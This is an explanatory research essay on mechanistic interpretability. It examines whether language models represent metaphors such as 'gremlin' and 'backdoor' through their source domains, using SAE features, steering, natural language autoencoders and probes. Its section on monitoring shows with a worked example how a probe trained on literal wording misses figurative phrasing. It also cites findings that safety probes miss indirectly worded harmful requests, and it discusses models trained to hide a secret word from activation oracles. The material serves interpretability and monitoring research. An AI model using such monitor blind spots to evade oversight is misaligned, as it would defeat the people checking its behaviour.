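Although the cameras are physical and the backdoor is part of a program, this result fits shared structure at least as well as source routing. A hidden camera and a software backdoor both give someone secret access, and a feature for secret access would belong to neither domain. The source domain of *backdoor* is a house, not surveillance equipment. If Claude understood backdoors through houses, the feature should also be active for an ordinary back door, but none of the listed images shows one. The two domains are closer than they first appear, because keyloggers and USB drives already have to do with computers.

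Lowering the feature's activation would be a useful next test. If Claude then noticed neither a backdoor in a program nor a camera hidden in a smoke alarm, it would probably be using the feature in the same way for both. To test source routing, a researcher would have to remove information about doors and buildings but leave information about secrecy intact, then check whether Claude still understood backdoors.

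### Errors in code

Templeton and colleagues also found a feature for errors in code. It was active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme programs. It also responded to division by zero and invalid input, but not to "rihgt" in an English sentence.

Claude seems to use this feature. When the researchers fixed it at a high value, Claude invented an error message for a correct program. When they fixed it at a strongly negative value, Claude ignored a real error and predicted what the program would have printed without the error.

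The difference between code and English is some evidence for a separate technical representation, because a feature for mistakes in general should have responded to both. But the researchers suspect that Claude has many features for different kinds of error, and one of the others could be more general. The feature tested here may have little to do with elusive failures, which often leave no visible mistake in the code. A researcher could check whether it responds to the description of the weekly failure, and then to a description of a kettle that switches off only when nobody is in the kitchen.

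Other features in the same study support different answers. One for transport was active for trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. It may represent a structure they share, such as a way through something, or Claude may simply treat wormholes as another form of transport because science-fiction characters travel through them. Features for legal and social immunity formed a group well apart from those for medical immunity, although both groups were in the same broad neighbourhood. This separation is consistent with Claude representing the senses separately.

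Whether a feature covers both physical and abstract cases can also depend on the size of the SAE. The smallest SAE had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. A larger SAE might also have separate features for hidden cameras and software backdoors, even with no change in Claude.

Large SAEs can miss concepts too. Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list them all. They estimate that an SAE would need about a billion working features to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. *Heisenbug* is rare, so it may not have a feature even if the model represents its meaning.

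An SAE can also split a continuous representation into separate features. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview by an interpretability company, describes a curved surface in a model's activations that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore". The SAE features along this surface had labels such as words beginning with "Hor", and none of the labels mentioned rhyme. Foxes and faults could also share a larger structure that no single feature represents, so the absence of a shared feature is weak evidence for separate senses.

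### Relations that survive a change of format

Evading detection is a relation between something and whoever is looking for it. To find out whether a model represents a relation abstractly, a researcher can keep the relation the same and change everything else. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, did this with two Llama 3.1 models, using a strict definition of an abstract representation:

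f(t(x)) = f(x)

Here x is an input that expresses a concept, t changes the input's format without changing the concept, and f maps an input to the model's representation of it. The equation must hold for every such t. For example, the representation of "opposite" should stay the same whether the input is pairs of opposites in English, pairs in French, or a multiple-choice question.

Opiełka and colleagues tested opposites, categories and translation. They recorded the output of each attention head for many prompts and compared the outputs in pairs. They looked for heads whose outputs were similar when two prompts involved the same concept and different otherwise. They added the outputs of the three best heads to get a *concept vector*.

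The vectors for one concept had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions, so they nearly met the definition. An older method, which uses activation patching to choose the heads that most affect the answer, produced vectors that grouped all the multiple-choice questions together, whatever concept they tested.

One experiment mixed two tasks in a single prompt to test whether the models could use concept vectors. Some examples paired a word with its opposite and others paired it with its French translation, so the model could reasonably continue with either. Adding the vector for opposites made an opposite more likely. An opposites vector taken from French examples worked about as well as one taken from English examples, but one taken from multiple-choice questions had almost no effect. Without examples in the prompt, the vectors produced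 the right answer only 14% of the time in the smaller model and 2% in the larger one.

Sometimes a model had the right concept vector and still gave the wrong answer. A model can represent a relation but fail to apply it. For example, it might represent the weekly failure as something that evades observation and still recommend a tool that disturbs the failure.

Activation patching also ranked many of the concept heads low, even when the researchers included all the formats. In the tests proposed for elusive failures, patching could therefore miss a general representation of evasion if other parts of the model influence the next token more. The low ranking might also mean that the concept heads contribute little to most answers.

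The method failed for "previous" and "next". Opiełka and colleagues used familiar lists, in which Tuesday follows Monday and *b* follows *a*, and an unfamiliar task, in which the answer was the letter or word after an asterisk, ignoring any dots. No head's outputs had a correlation above 0.16 with these concepts, while the maximum for the other concepts was 0.75. Yet the larger model answered 98% of the questions about familiar lists correctly and 62% of those in the unfamiliar task, so it must have been using something more specific than a shared idea of "next".

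Another test used puzzles with shuffled alphabets, where the model had to work out which letter came next in the new order. The larger model scored 35% with the normal alphabet, 10% with two letters out of place and zero with ten. It could apparently continue a sequence it had memorised but not apply "next" to a new one. The researchers looked only for linear representations, so the models may represent "next" in a nonlinear way that the method couldn't detect.

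For elusive failures, t would change the domain, from a hunted fox to a recorded fault. This is a larger change than translating a pair of opposites into French, and is closer to comparing Monday and Tuesday with letters around an asterisk. The success with opposites is therefore only limited evidence of shared structure between foxes and faults.

### The opposite of small

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives another example of a relation that isn't tied to one language. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of *small* in several languages, the same features for smallness and oppositeness activated each time. These features led to a representation of largeness, which the model then output in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller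 model.

This supports the earlier caution about comparing English with Japanese, since a model may represent a software fault in the same way in both. It is weaker evidence about whether domains share features. A model could share features between languages and still represent each domain separately, because *small* and its French translation, *petit*, have nearly the same meaning, whereas a fox and a software fault are different things. Comparing a small house with a small chance would be more informative, because "small chance" uses a size word for something that has no physical size.

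A finding in the same publication makes the wording-only answer harder to test. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, features for *rabbit* were active before it began the line ending in that word. Suppressing them made Claude end the line with "habit" instead. A probe might therefore find creature content long before a model writes *gremlin*, simply because the model has already selected that word. To rule this out, a researcher could ask the model to give its diagnosis in a form that cannot contain a metaphor, such as the number of the best tool in a list.

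### Neurons with offshoots

Researchers turned to SAEs partly because many individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of Goodfire, argued that most of these things are related, because a neuron starts with one job and develops offshoots of it during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so the two would seem unrelated without the middle step.

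In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of *neuron poles* (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activations) have one main job, and about 7% have two related jobs. These figures depend on how many weak activations the researcher includes and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

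A neuron could come to detect figurative uses in the same way. It might first detect gremlins in stories, then a gremlin in an aircraft engine, and finally an intermittent fault with no mention of a creature. Its response to the fault would then have developed from its response to the stories, and the neuron would connect the two.

The "diy" neuron doesn't test this idea, because an abbreviation and its full form mean the same thing. Researchers could test it by examining copies of a model saved during training. If a neuron responded to creatures first and plain descriptions of faults later, its response to faults may well have developed from its response to creatures. If it responded to both from the start, or to faults first, the metaphor probably didn't lead it to respond to faults.

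Even a clear offshoot would leave open how the trained model uses the neuron. A neuron in an MLP adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream:

h′ = h + aw

Here a is the neuron's activation and w is its output vector. If a neuron is positively active for both the creature and the fault, it adds the same content in both cases, in different amounts. That content could be about creatures, which would suggest source routing, or about hiding, which would suggest shared structure. Any information that distinguishes the creature from the fault must come from elsewhere in the model.

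Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what activates neurons and what they add. In about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active for questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about who wrote the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it added "John".

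A neuron for *bug* could likewise link insects and faults only because they share a word. Like the "diy" neuron, the "John" neuron isn't evidence about figurative meanings that developed from literal ones, since neither John is a metaphor for the other.

A neuron's weak response to a secondary use may also have little effect. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that most neurons in a larger Qwen model had a single role or one far more important than the rest. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. If a gremlin neuron responded strongly to stories and weakly to server faults, removing it would probably have little effect on the model's diagnosis of a fault.

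Many neurons usually contribute to each prediction, so even a strong offshoot would be only part of how a model represents a fault. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire's work, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In the four model families without separate expert networks, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, though sometimes a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Ablating creature content would therefore mean removing a whole group of neurons and comparing the result with removing an equally large group for another topic.

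### Shared directions between unrelated meanings

Two concepts with no obvious connection can also overlap inside a model. In *Signal in the Noise* (presented at ICLR 2026), Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) examined this in Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small by comparing the directions of SAE features. They called the cosine similarity between two of these directions *interference*.

Some interference between features is unavoidable. Each SAE has 32,768 features, but GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so at most 768 feature directions can be perpendicular to one another. If two unit vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.4, adding ten units of the first also adds four units along the second. Steering towards one topic can therefore affect another, even if the topics are unrelated.

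Gong and colleagues steered the models with features whose meanings seemed unrelated to the target, and found larger effects when the interference was stronger. Some of the overlaps also transferred to much larger models. For example, they took text that activated features overlapping with locations in the small models and put it before a prompt for Llama 3.1 70B. Location words were then among the model's thirty most likely next tokens 28% of the time, compared with 24% after random text. For other topics and models, there was sometimes no reliable difference.

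The researchers then asked two language models to look for less obvious connections in 459,229 pairs with high interference and dissimilar descriptions. At least one model found a plausible connection in only 27.7% of them. In a separate test, a judge compared pairs with high and low interference whose descriptions were equally dissimilar. It chose the high-interference pair as more closely related 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Interference therefore seems to be related to meaning, but it doesn't reliably show whether the two features in a particular pair are related.

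Some of the pairs may have a connection the judges missed. Both saw no link in a pair involving Beethoven and suffering, but the researchers suggest it could come from writing about his deafness. Cammarata's offshoots might explain other pairs, if an intermediate step like "diy" has gone unnoticed. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since one compared SAE directions in small, older models and the other mostly examined individual neurons in newer ones.

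Interference could produce false evidence for source routing. If steering with a creature direction changes a model's diagnosis of the weekly failure, that direction might overlap with one for software faults for reasons unrelated to metaphor. A fair control would steer with directions for other topics, such as furniture, that overlap with the fault direction by the same amount. If these changed the diagnosis as much as the creature direction did, the result would not be evidence that the model uses the gremlin metaphor.

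### Why the days of the week form a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that a model's activations for the days of the week, plotted in two dimensions, form a ring with Sunday next to Monday. The months form a similar ring. These shapes may be evidence of metaphor, since people often describe time in spatial terms, but they don't establish that the model understands time through space.

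But the circle is in activation space, where everything a model represents has a position. It shows which days have similar activations, but it doesn't show that the model represents Monday as a place.

Text alone can produce such a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces the shape to how often words occur together. January tends to appear in contexts similar to those of December and February, and less similar to those of July. Suppose that the similarity between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar. If k is a month's number, from 0 for January to 11 for December, a natural way to place the months in two dimensions is

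x = cos(2πk/12), y = sin(2πk/12)

Neighbouring months are then about 0.52 apart, and months half a year apart are at a distance of 2. December is next to January because the calendar repeats. The calculation does not involve physical space.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) proves a more general version of this result and applies it to musical chords as well as months. Chords also form a circle, because their relationships repeat in a regular pattern. Researchers should therefore expect to find a circle in a model's activations for many concepts that repeat, whether or not people describe them with spatial metaphors.

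It is unclear whether the weekday circle represents time as continuous. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* found that, in Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" moved towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. But *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examined how sensitive models are to changes along the circle and which parts of it their activations occupy. It found little evidence that the arcs between the days represent meaningful times, and described the arrangement as seven separate spokes.

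To show that a model understands time through space, researchers would need to change its spatial representations and observe an effect on its reasoning about time. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) provides a possible starting point. It identified a three-dimensional subspace that represents where objects are, then steered a model along it to change descriptions such as "above" or "left of", succeeding 74.3% of the time.

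A researcher could remove the same subspace while a model answers questions such as whether a meeting on Tuesday comes before one on Thursday. The questions should avoid ambiguous words such as *forward*. If removing the subspace impaired the model's answers more than removing three random directions did, but had little effect on its answers about prices or colours, the model would probably be using spatial information to reason about time. There is some reason to doubt that it would, because Opiełka and colleagues found no common linear representation for the day after Monday and the letter after an asterisk, although both involve the next item in a sequence.

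## What this means for naming features and steering concepts

Giving a feature or direction inside a model a name such as "goblins" already favours one of the four answers. A small calculation with invented numbers shows what evidence would justify that name.

### A calculation with three axes

Suppose a model represented each thing with only three numbers: how much it is a creature, how much it evades detection, and how much it relates to software. A goblin would be (1, 1, 0), a cow (1, 0, 0), and a bug that any programmer can reproduce (0, 0, 1). An elusive bug would be (1, 1, 1) under source routing and (0, 1, 1) under shared structure.

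Subtracting the reproducible bug from the elusive one leaves whatever makes the bug elusive:

Source routing: (1, 1, 1) − (0, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 0)

Shared structure: (0, 1, 1) − (0, 0, 1) = (0, 1, 0)

The cosine similarity between this difference and the goblin vector is 1 under source routing and 1/√2, or about 0.71, under shared structure. Both values are high, and nobody knows in advance how similar the two vectors should be in a real model, so a researcher who found 0.71 could easily conclude that the model represents elusive bugs as goblins.

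The cow is a better comparison because cows don't hide. The dot product of the difference with the cow is 1 under source routing and 0 under shared structure. In practice, a researcher would average over many conspicuous animals, since a single cow would also bring in associations with farms and milk.

If the technical and creature senses were separate, we would need a fourth axis for a purely technical property, such as "intermittent". The difference would lie along that axis, and its dot product with both the goblin and the cow would be 0. If the metaphor were only a matter of wording, the creature value would stay at 0 until the model was about to write a metaphor.

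Real measurements would be less tidy. If the elusive bug had a creature value of 0.3, perhaps because *gremlin* was a likely next word, its cosine with the goblin would be 0.88 and its dot product with the cow would be 0.3. We couldn't tell from either number whether the model uses the creature content.

### Removing the creature axis

To find out, the researcher can set the creature value to zero and see whether debugging suffers. Suppose the model recommends a less intrusive tool whenever a score passes a threshold. Let x be the creature value and y the evasion value:

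| | Elusive bug | Score | Threshold | Score before removal | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source routing | (1, 1, 1) | x + y | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Unused creature content | (1, 1, 1) | y | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared structure | (0, 1, 1) | y | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Only the source-routing model stops recommending the right tool. It represents the bug exactly as the model with unused creature content does, so no probe or similarity score could have distinguished the two.

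Real models don't always respond to removal so simply. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to one in neuroscience. A zebra finch's song breaks down at once when researchers briefly silence a certain brain region, but it recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing disrupts other circuits that can work without the region once they have adjusted. Similarly, when researchers disable attention heads in a language model, later components partly compensate for them. This is another reason ablation can miss creature content that a model normally uses.

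If removing the creature content does make the advice worse, the researcher still has to find out what that content contributed. If it supplies the idea of approaching quietly, removing it should affect the choice between intrusive and unintrusive tools, but not the choice of which log file to open. If both choices get worse, the removal has probably done more general damage.

Activation patching can also mislead. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, describe a case that Makelov and colleagues identified in 2024. Applied to creatures, it would work like this. A model has one number that is 1 for text about creatures, but nothing later in the model reads it. A second number would change the diagnosis, but it is always 0 in ordinary text. A sentence about a fox is therefore (1, 0) and the description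 of the weekly failure is (0, 0). A researcher patches along the direction halfway between the two axes, d = (1, 1)/√2:

(0, 0) + [d · (1, 0)] d = (0.5, 0.5)

The second number is now 0.5, so the diagnosis changes. The experiment seems to show that creature content affects debugging, but the patch created a route that the model never uses on its own.

SAEs add a smaller complication because they don't reconstruct activations perfectly. If a researcher deletes a creature feature from the reconstructed vector and puts that vector into the model, any drop in the model's performance could come from the SAE's errors rather than the deletion. It is safer to subtract only the feature's contribution from the original activations, h′ = h − aᵢdᵢ, which leaves the rest of the activations unchanged.

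### When the label is wrong

A large SAE has too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers usually use a language model. The model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. It then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be in other passages. The description's score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations.

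Suppose a feature represents a hidden cause, something unseen that makes things go wrong. The feature might be most active in stories about goblins that sour the milk at night. A model labeling the feature from those stories alone would reasonably call it "goblins", and an engineer who later saw it activate on a server fault would think they had found source routing.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found several labels that were wrong in similar ways. They examined public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 features per layer and labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini. One feature, labelled "references to coffee", activates on the letters "coff", including those in *coffin*. Another, with a label about Morocco, also activates on *morsel* and *morals*. A feature labelled "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" activates just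 as strongly when a photographer adjusts a camera's exposure. A feature labelled as representing drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", doesn't activate on *coffee* alone but does activate on "cup of poison".

Some labels were accurate. A different coffee feature was active for coffee in English, German and Japanese, and increasing it changed a model's answer about its favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. But a reader couldn't have told from the labels which features would behave as described. For each of the five features in layer 18 with labels about coffee, Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases to suit the label. The intended feature was the most active in only two of the five sets.

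They picked their examples by hand from one fairly small model, so their results don't show how common such errors are. But the errors are easy to imagine for software. For example, a feature labelled "gremlins" could respond to any mention of mischief.

Lamsiyah and colleagues class a label as weakly supported if the only evidence is a selection of passages that activate the feature. The evidence is better if the label predicts the feature's activity in new passages, and better still if these include *hard negatives*, passages that resemble the positive examples but lack the property in question. For the supposed goblin feature, a researcher could compare what three possible labels predict:

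| Sentence | "Goblins" | "Evades detection" | "Hidden cause" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goblin runs the village bakery. | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| A moth rests unseen on bark of its own colour. | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| The lights flicker and nobody knows why. | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
| The program crashes whenever someone presses Save. | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
| The program fails about once a week, and never while we are recording what it does. | Inactive | Active | Active |

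The goblin baker example is the most useful hard negative. If a feature is active on the flickering lights example but not on the goblin baker one, it shouldn't be called "goblins", no matter how many of its top examples mention goblins.

A high-scoring label may not describe anything the model has learned. In experiments cited by the survey, SAE features from models with random weights scored about as well as features from trained models in several settings. These labels also describe only what activates a feature, not what it contributes to the output. Researchers have to test that separately by changing the feature.

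### Descriptions that bring their own metaphors

Since May 2026, researchers have had another way to put activations into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the *verbaliser*, turns an activation vector into a few short paragraphs of text. The other, the *reconstructor*, tries to rebuild the vector from the text alone. Training rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. Researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

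FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation.

Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring models' internals, now offers SAE labels written with these *natural language autoencoders*, or NLAs. An NLA could easily add a metaphor that the activations don't contain, because its verbaliser starts as a copy of a language model and has therefore learned how engineers talk. If it produces "a gremlin in the payment system" when the input describes the fault plainly, the metaphor may come from the model being studied or from the verbaliser. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports evidence that the explanations draw on the verbaliser's own processing.

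A second possible source is the model that writes the examples for early training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 guess what a model would be thinking about as it read various texts, and the style of those guesses persisted through later training. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested on Qwen2.5-7B whether metaphors persist too. Claude had to work a love of ancient Carthage into every example, so it compared the momentum of a list to Carthage's "legendary merchant networks". After 100 of 780 steps of reinforcement learning, only 9% of the verbaliser's explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps 0.6% did.

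This is probably because the explanations have a length limit, and Carthage takes up space without helping the reconstructor. That is reassuring about metaphors that add nothing, but *gremlin* conveys in one word that something is faulty, intermittent and hard to find. The reconstructor could learn to map "gremlin" to only those properties, and nothing about a creature, in which case there would be no reason for training to remove the word.

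Good reconstruction doesn't show that an explanation is true, either. In another version of the experiment, Claude wrote deliberately false examples. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, almost as high as the normal NLA's 0.70, but only 0.7% of its claims plausibly described the text, compared with 7.6% for the normal NLA. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) similarly found that reconstruction can depend on wording whose content is false.

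*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked explanations from four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in these explanations had no support in the text or contradicted it. The explanations were still informative, since another model given only an explanation could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that broad themes were more often right than names or quotations. An explanation that mentions an intermittent fault is therefore more trustworthy than one that specifies a green goblin in the database.

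These checks are particularly weak for studying metaphor because they compare an explanation with the text, not with the model's internal state. The description of the weekly failure mentions no creature, so if the model did represent the failure through creatures and the verbaliser correctly reported this, Lek and colleagues' method would count the report as unsupported.

Editing the explanation offers a better check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took an explanation that mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit", changed the rabbit to a mouse, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results gave them a steering direction:

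Δ = reconstruction(edited text) − reconstruction(original text)

Adding Δ to Claude's activations made it end the poem with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In the fault example, a researcher could replace "gremlin" with "intermittent fault that nobody can observe". If the reconstruction stayed as accurate, the metaphor probably came from the verbaliser. If it got worse, the researcher could check whether Δ had a creature component and whether removing it affected the diagnosis.

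Newer natural language autoencoders may be more reliable. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026) introduced changes that reduce the number of false claims, but also found that long training can hurt performance on some tests. Asking for a label without metaphors is unlikely to be enough, because Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri found that models asked for literal paraphrases still put metaphors in them.

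### Which examples define a direction

People who build steering directions choose the meaning themselves, sometimes by accident. A difference of means contains everything that distinguishes one set of examples from the other, so its meaning depends as much on the contrast examples as on the examples of the concept. In the three-axis model, a researcher could subtract different things from the same goblin. A draught that nobody can trace, for instance, would be (0, 1, 0), because it evades detection but isn't a creature. The last column shows what happens to a reproducible bug, (0, 0, 1), after adding each direction at a strength of 1:

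| Contrast example | Goblin minus contrast | Reproducible bug after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1), an elusive bug |
| Untraceable draught | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1), a bug with creature content that doesn't hide |
| Reproducible bug | (1, 1, −1) | (1, 1, 0), a goblin |

A researcher could call all three "the goblin direction". The one made with the cow contains no creature content, so if it improved a model's debugging, that would not be evidence for source routing. The one made with the reproducible bug leaves out software, so a model steered with it might start telling a fairy tale.

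The same thing can happen with more serious concepts, such as evil. A model asked for evil answers tends to write like a film villain. A direction made by subtracting ordinary answers from these may then have as much to do with dread as with evil, and gloomy but harmless answers can score highly on it. Including gloomy, harmless answers in the contrast set would remove much of the dread from the direction.

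Directions from SAEs don't require a contrast set, but their labels can be misleading. Ronge and colleagues suppressed a feature labeled as exposure to hazards while Llama was writing about cameras. The model stopped mentioning exposure and wrote about changing how a picture looks instead. A safety team that relied on the label and suppressed this feature to reduce talk of hazards would also have changed the model's advice on photography.

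The strength of steering can also affect how a feature is interpreted. Ronge and colleagues used a feature for tennis to steer the completion of "My favorite sport is", which the model normally completed with "baseball". At a strength of 1, the model chose soccer and also mentioned basketball. Tennis appeared only at a strength of 2. Someone who tried only the lower strength might have concluded that the feature represented sport in general.

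### Where steering works

Even a well-chosen direction may have no effect at a particular layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a test to run before steering. A model converts its final activations into next-token probabilities, and the same conversion can be applied to the activations at an earlier layer. Billa calls the share of prompts for which the earlier layer gives the correct token *linear accuracy*. A second measure uses a small neural network trained for the purpose, which can also recover information stored in a more complicated form.

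The two measures distinguish three situations. If even the trained network fails, the layer probably doesn't contain the concept yet, and no steering method will work there. If the network succeeds but linear accuracy is low, the concept is present in a form that a difference of means can't easily influence. If linear accuracy is high, simple steering should work.

The explanation is that the conversion is roughly linear. If C stands for the conversion and d for the steering direction, then

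C(h + αd) ≈ C(h) + αC(d)

Steering raises a word's probability more when C(d) gives that word a higher score. Billa tested 24 concepts, each with two possible answers, in five models with up to 8 billion weights. The rank correlation between a concept's best linear accuracy and its largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91. Continents had a linear accuracy of about 0.7 and were easy to steer. Concepts involving odd and even numbers had a linear accuracy below 0.05, and steering had little effect on them.

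Many researchers steer at the middle layer, but for factual concepts in Gemma 2 2B, steering did nothing there and worked in late layers. The trained network could recover most answers at the middle layer, but linear accuracy was zero. The middle layer was suitable for other behaviour, such as making a model refuse a request, so the best layer depends on what is being steered.

Billa's results suggest that a goblin direction could be easy to steer for reasons unrelated to how a model understands faults. Steering along it has an obvious word to make more likely, *goblin*, while no single word expresses "hidden cause". A researcher might therefore find that goblin steering has a strong effect and hidden-cause steering has almost none, even in a model that debugs software using only the concept of a hidden cause.

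Billa tested only tasks with single-token answers and measured the change in the answer's probability. A numbered list of debugging tools would suit this method, because mentioning more goblins wouldn't change the answer.

### Monitoring figurative language

Companies also use probes to watch for particular concepts while a model runs. For example, a company might want an alert whenever its coding assistant suspects a fault that it can't reproduce. A probe trained only on literal descriptions of such faults may miss cases where the assistant writes about gremlins instead.

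This could happen even if the model represents the two descriptions as equally elusive. Suppose the probe takes two numbers as input, one for evading detection and one for technical wording. Literal descriptions of elusive faults are (1, 1), and the contrast examples, taken from everyday conversation, are (0, 0). A difference-of-means probe adds the two numbers, so the elusive faults score 2 and the conversations score 0. The company sets the threshold at 1.5 to avoid false alarms. "There's a gremlin in the payment system" is (1, 0), so it scores 1 and the probe doesn't flag it.

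Using technical descriptions of reproducible faults, represented as (0, 1), as the contrast examples would solve the problem. The difference would then be (1, 0), so the probe would ignore technical wording and, with a threshold of 0.5, catch the gremlin example. But a probe trained to treat "gremlin" as a warning sign would raise false alarms at a games studio, where someone might report that a gremlin character is the wrong colour.

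Nobody appears to have tested whether a probe for one concept transfers between literal and figurative wording. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) provides the closest evidence, finding that probes for harmful requests miss more of them when the same intent is worded indirectly. Metaphors may cause similar misses, but many of them are direct, and a request can be indirect without using one.

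Existing directions for figurative language can't fill the gap, because the metaphor subspace that Li and colleagues found relates to whether a phrase is figurative, regardless of its subject. The results from Ghosh and Jiang give a reason to expect some loss of accuracy, since a probe that had partly learned concreteness from its literal examples would score the same noun differently in a metaphor.

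*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) used a design that would suit the missing experiment. It trained probes to identify which of five concepts a model was hiding. Each probe was trained on one of sixteen combinations of training and prompting, then tested on the other fifteen. A researcher could vary wording in the same way, with one set of reports that describes faults plainly and others that blame gremlins, describe a hunt, or use *heisenbug*. Each set would also need reproducible faults described in the same style, so that a probe couldn't identify the concept from style alone.

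If a probe trained on plain reports worked on all the others, the model would probably have a representation of elusiveness that doesn't depend on the metaphor. If the probe failed only on the gremlin reports, the model might represent those faults differently, or the probe might have learned something about style. Training another probe on the gremlin reports and testing it on the plain ones would help separate these explanations.

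### Banning a word

OpenAI told Codex not to mention goblins without good reason in order to fix a problem with its wording. Whether such a ban changes anything besides the wording depends on how it works.

The simplest ban blocks a token at the very end. The model computes its probabilities as usual, the software sets the banned word's probability to zero, and the others grow to fill the gap:

p′(word) = p(word) / [1 − p(banned word)]

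Suppose the model gives *goblin* a probability of 0.3, *gremlin* 0.2 and *fault* 0.5. Banning *goblin* raises *gremlin* to 0.29 and *fault* to 0.71. The ban doesn't change any of the activations that led to this choice of word.

A written instruction like OpenAI's changes the model's activations because it is part of the input. But an instruction not to mention goblins also adds the word "goblins" to that input. It could make the model avoid the word without changing how the model represents a fault.

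Suppressing a feature inside the model can have the same result. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed the feature that is active for "coff", Llama wrote "casket" instead of "coffin" for what people lowered at a funeral, so it had lost the word but still had the concept.

Researchers have also trained models to keep a particular word secret. *Activation Oracles* (2025) is among the works that use these models as a test. It checks whether an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, can recover the secret word. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, simple probes could still identify the hidden concept across many conditions. These models had learned the secret through special training and had to keep track of it to hide it, so the result may not apply to an ordinary ban. But it shows that a concept can be easy to read from a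 model's activations even when the word for it never appears.

Anyone who uses an oracle to look for banned goblins should allow for mistakes. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, note that oracles' answers come with no measure of confidence. For answers in an oracle's own words, the best guide they found was how often it gave the same answer in twenty attempts. But consistency wouldn't rule out a shared bias, since an oracle that had learned to associate faults with gremlins could give the same wrong answer all twenty times.

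A ban on words like "gremlin" is more likely to affect a model that reasons in writing before it answers, because the model reads its own earlier words. If it writes "this gremlin hides when we log", later steps can draw on what it knows about gremlins, which they may not do if it has to write "this fault disappears when we log". A researcher could have the model diagnose a set of elusive faults with and without the ban, count the correct diagnoses, and then repeat the comparison with written reasoning switched off. If the ban lowered the score only when the model reasoned in writing, the metaphor would be helping through the text, and the model's internal representation of the fault might not include a creature.
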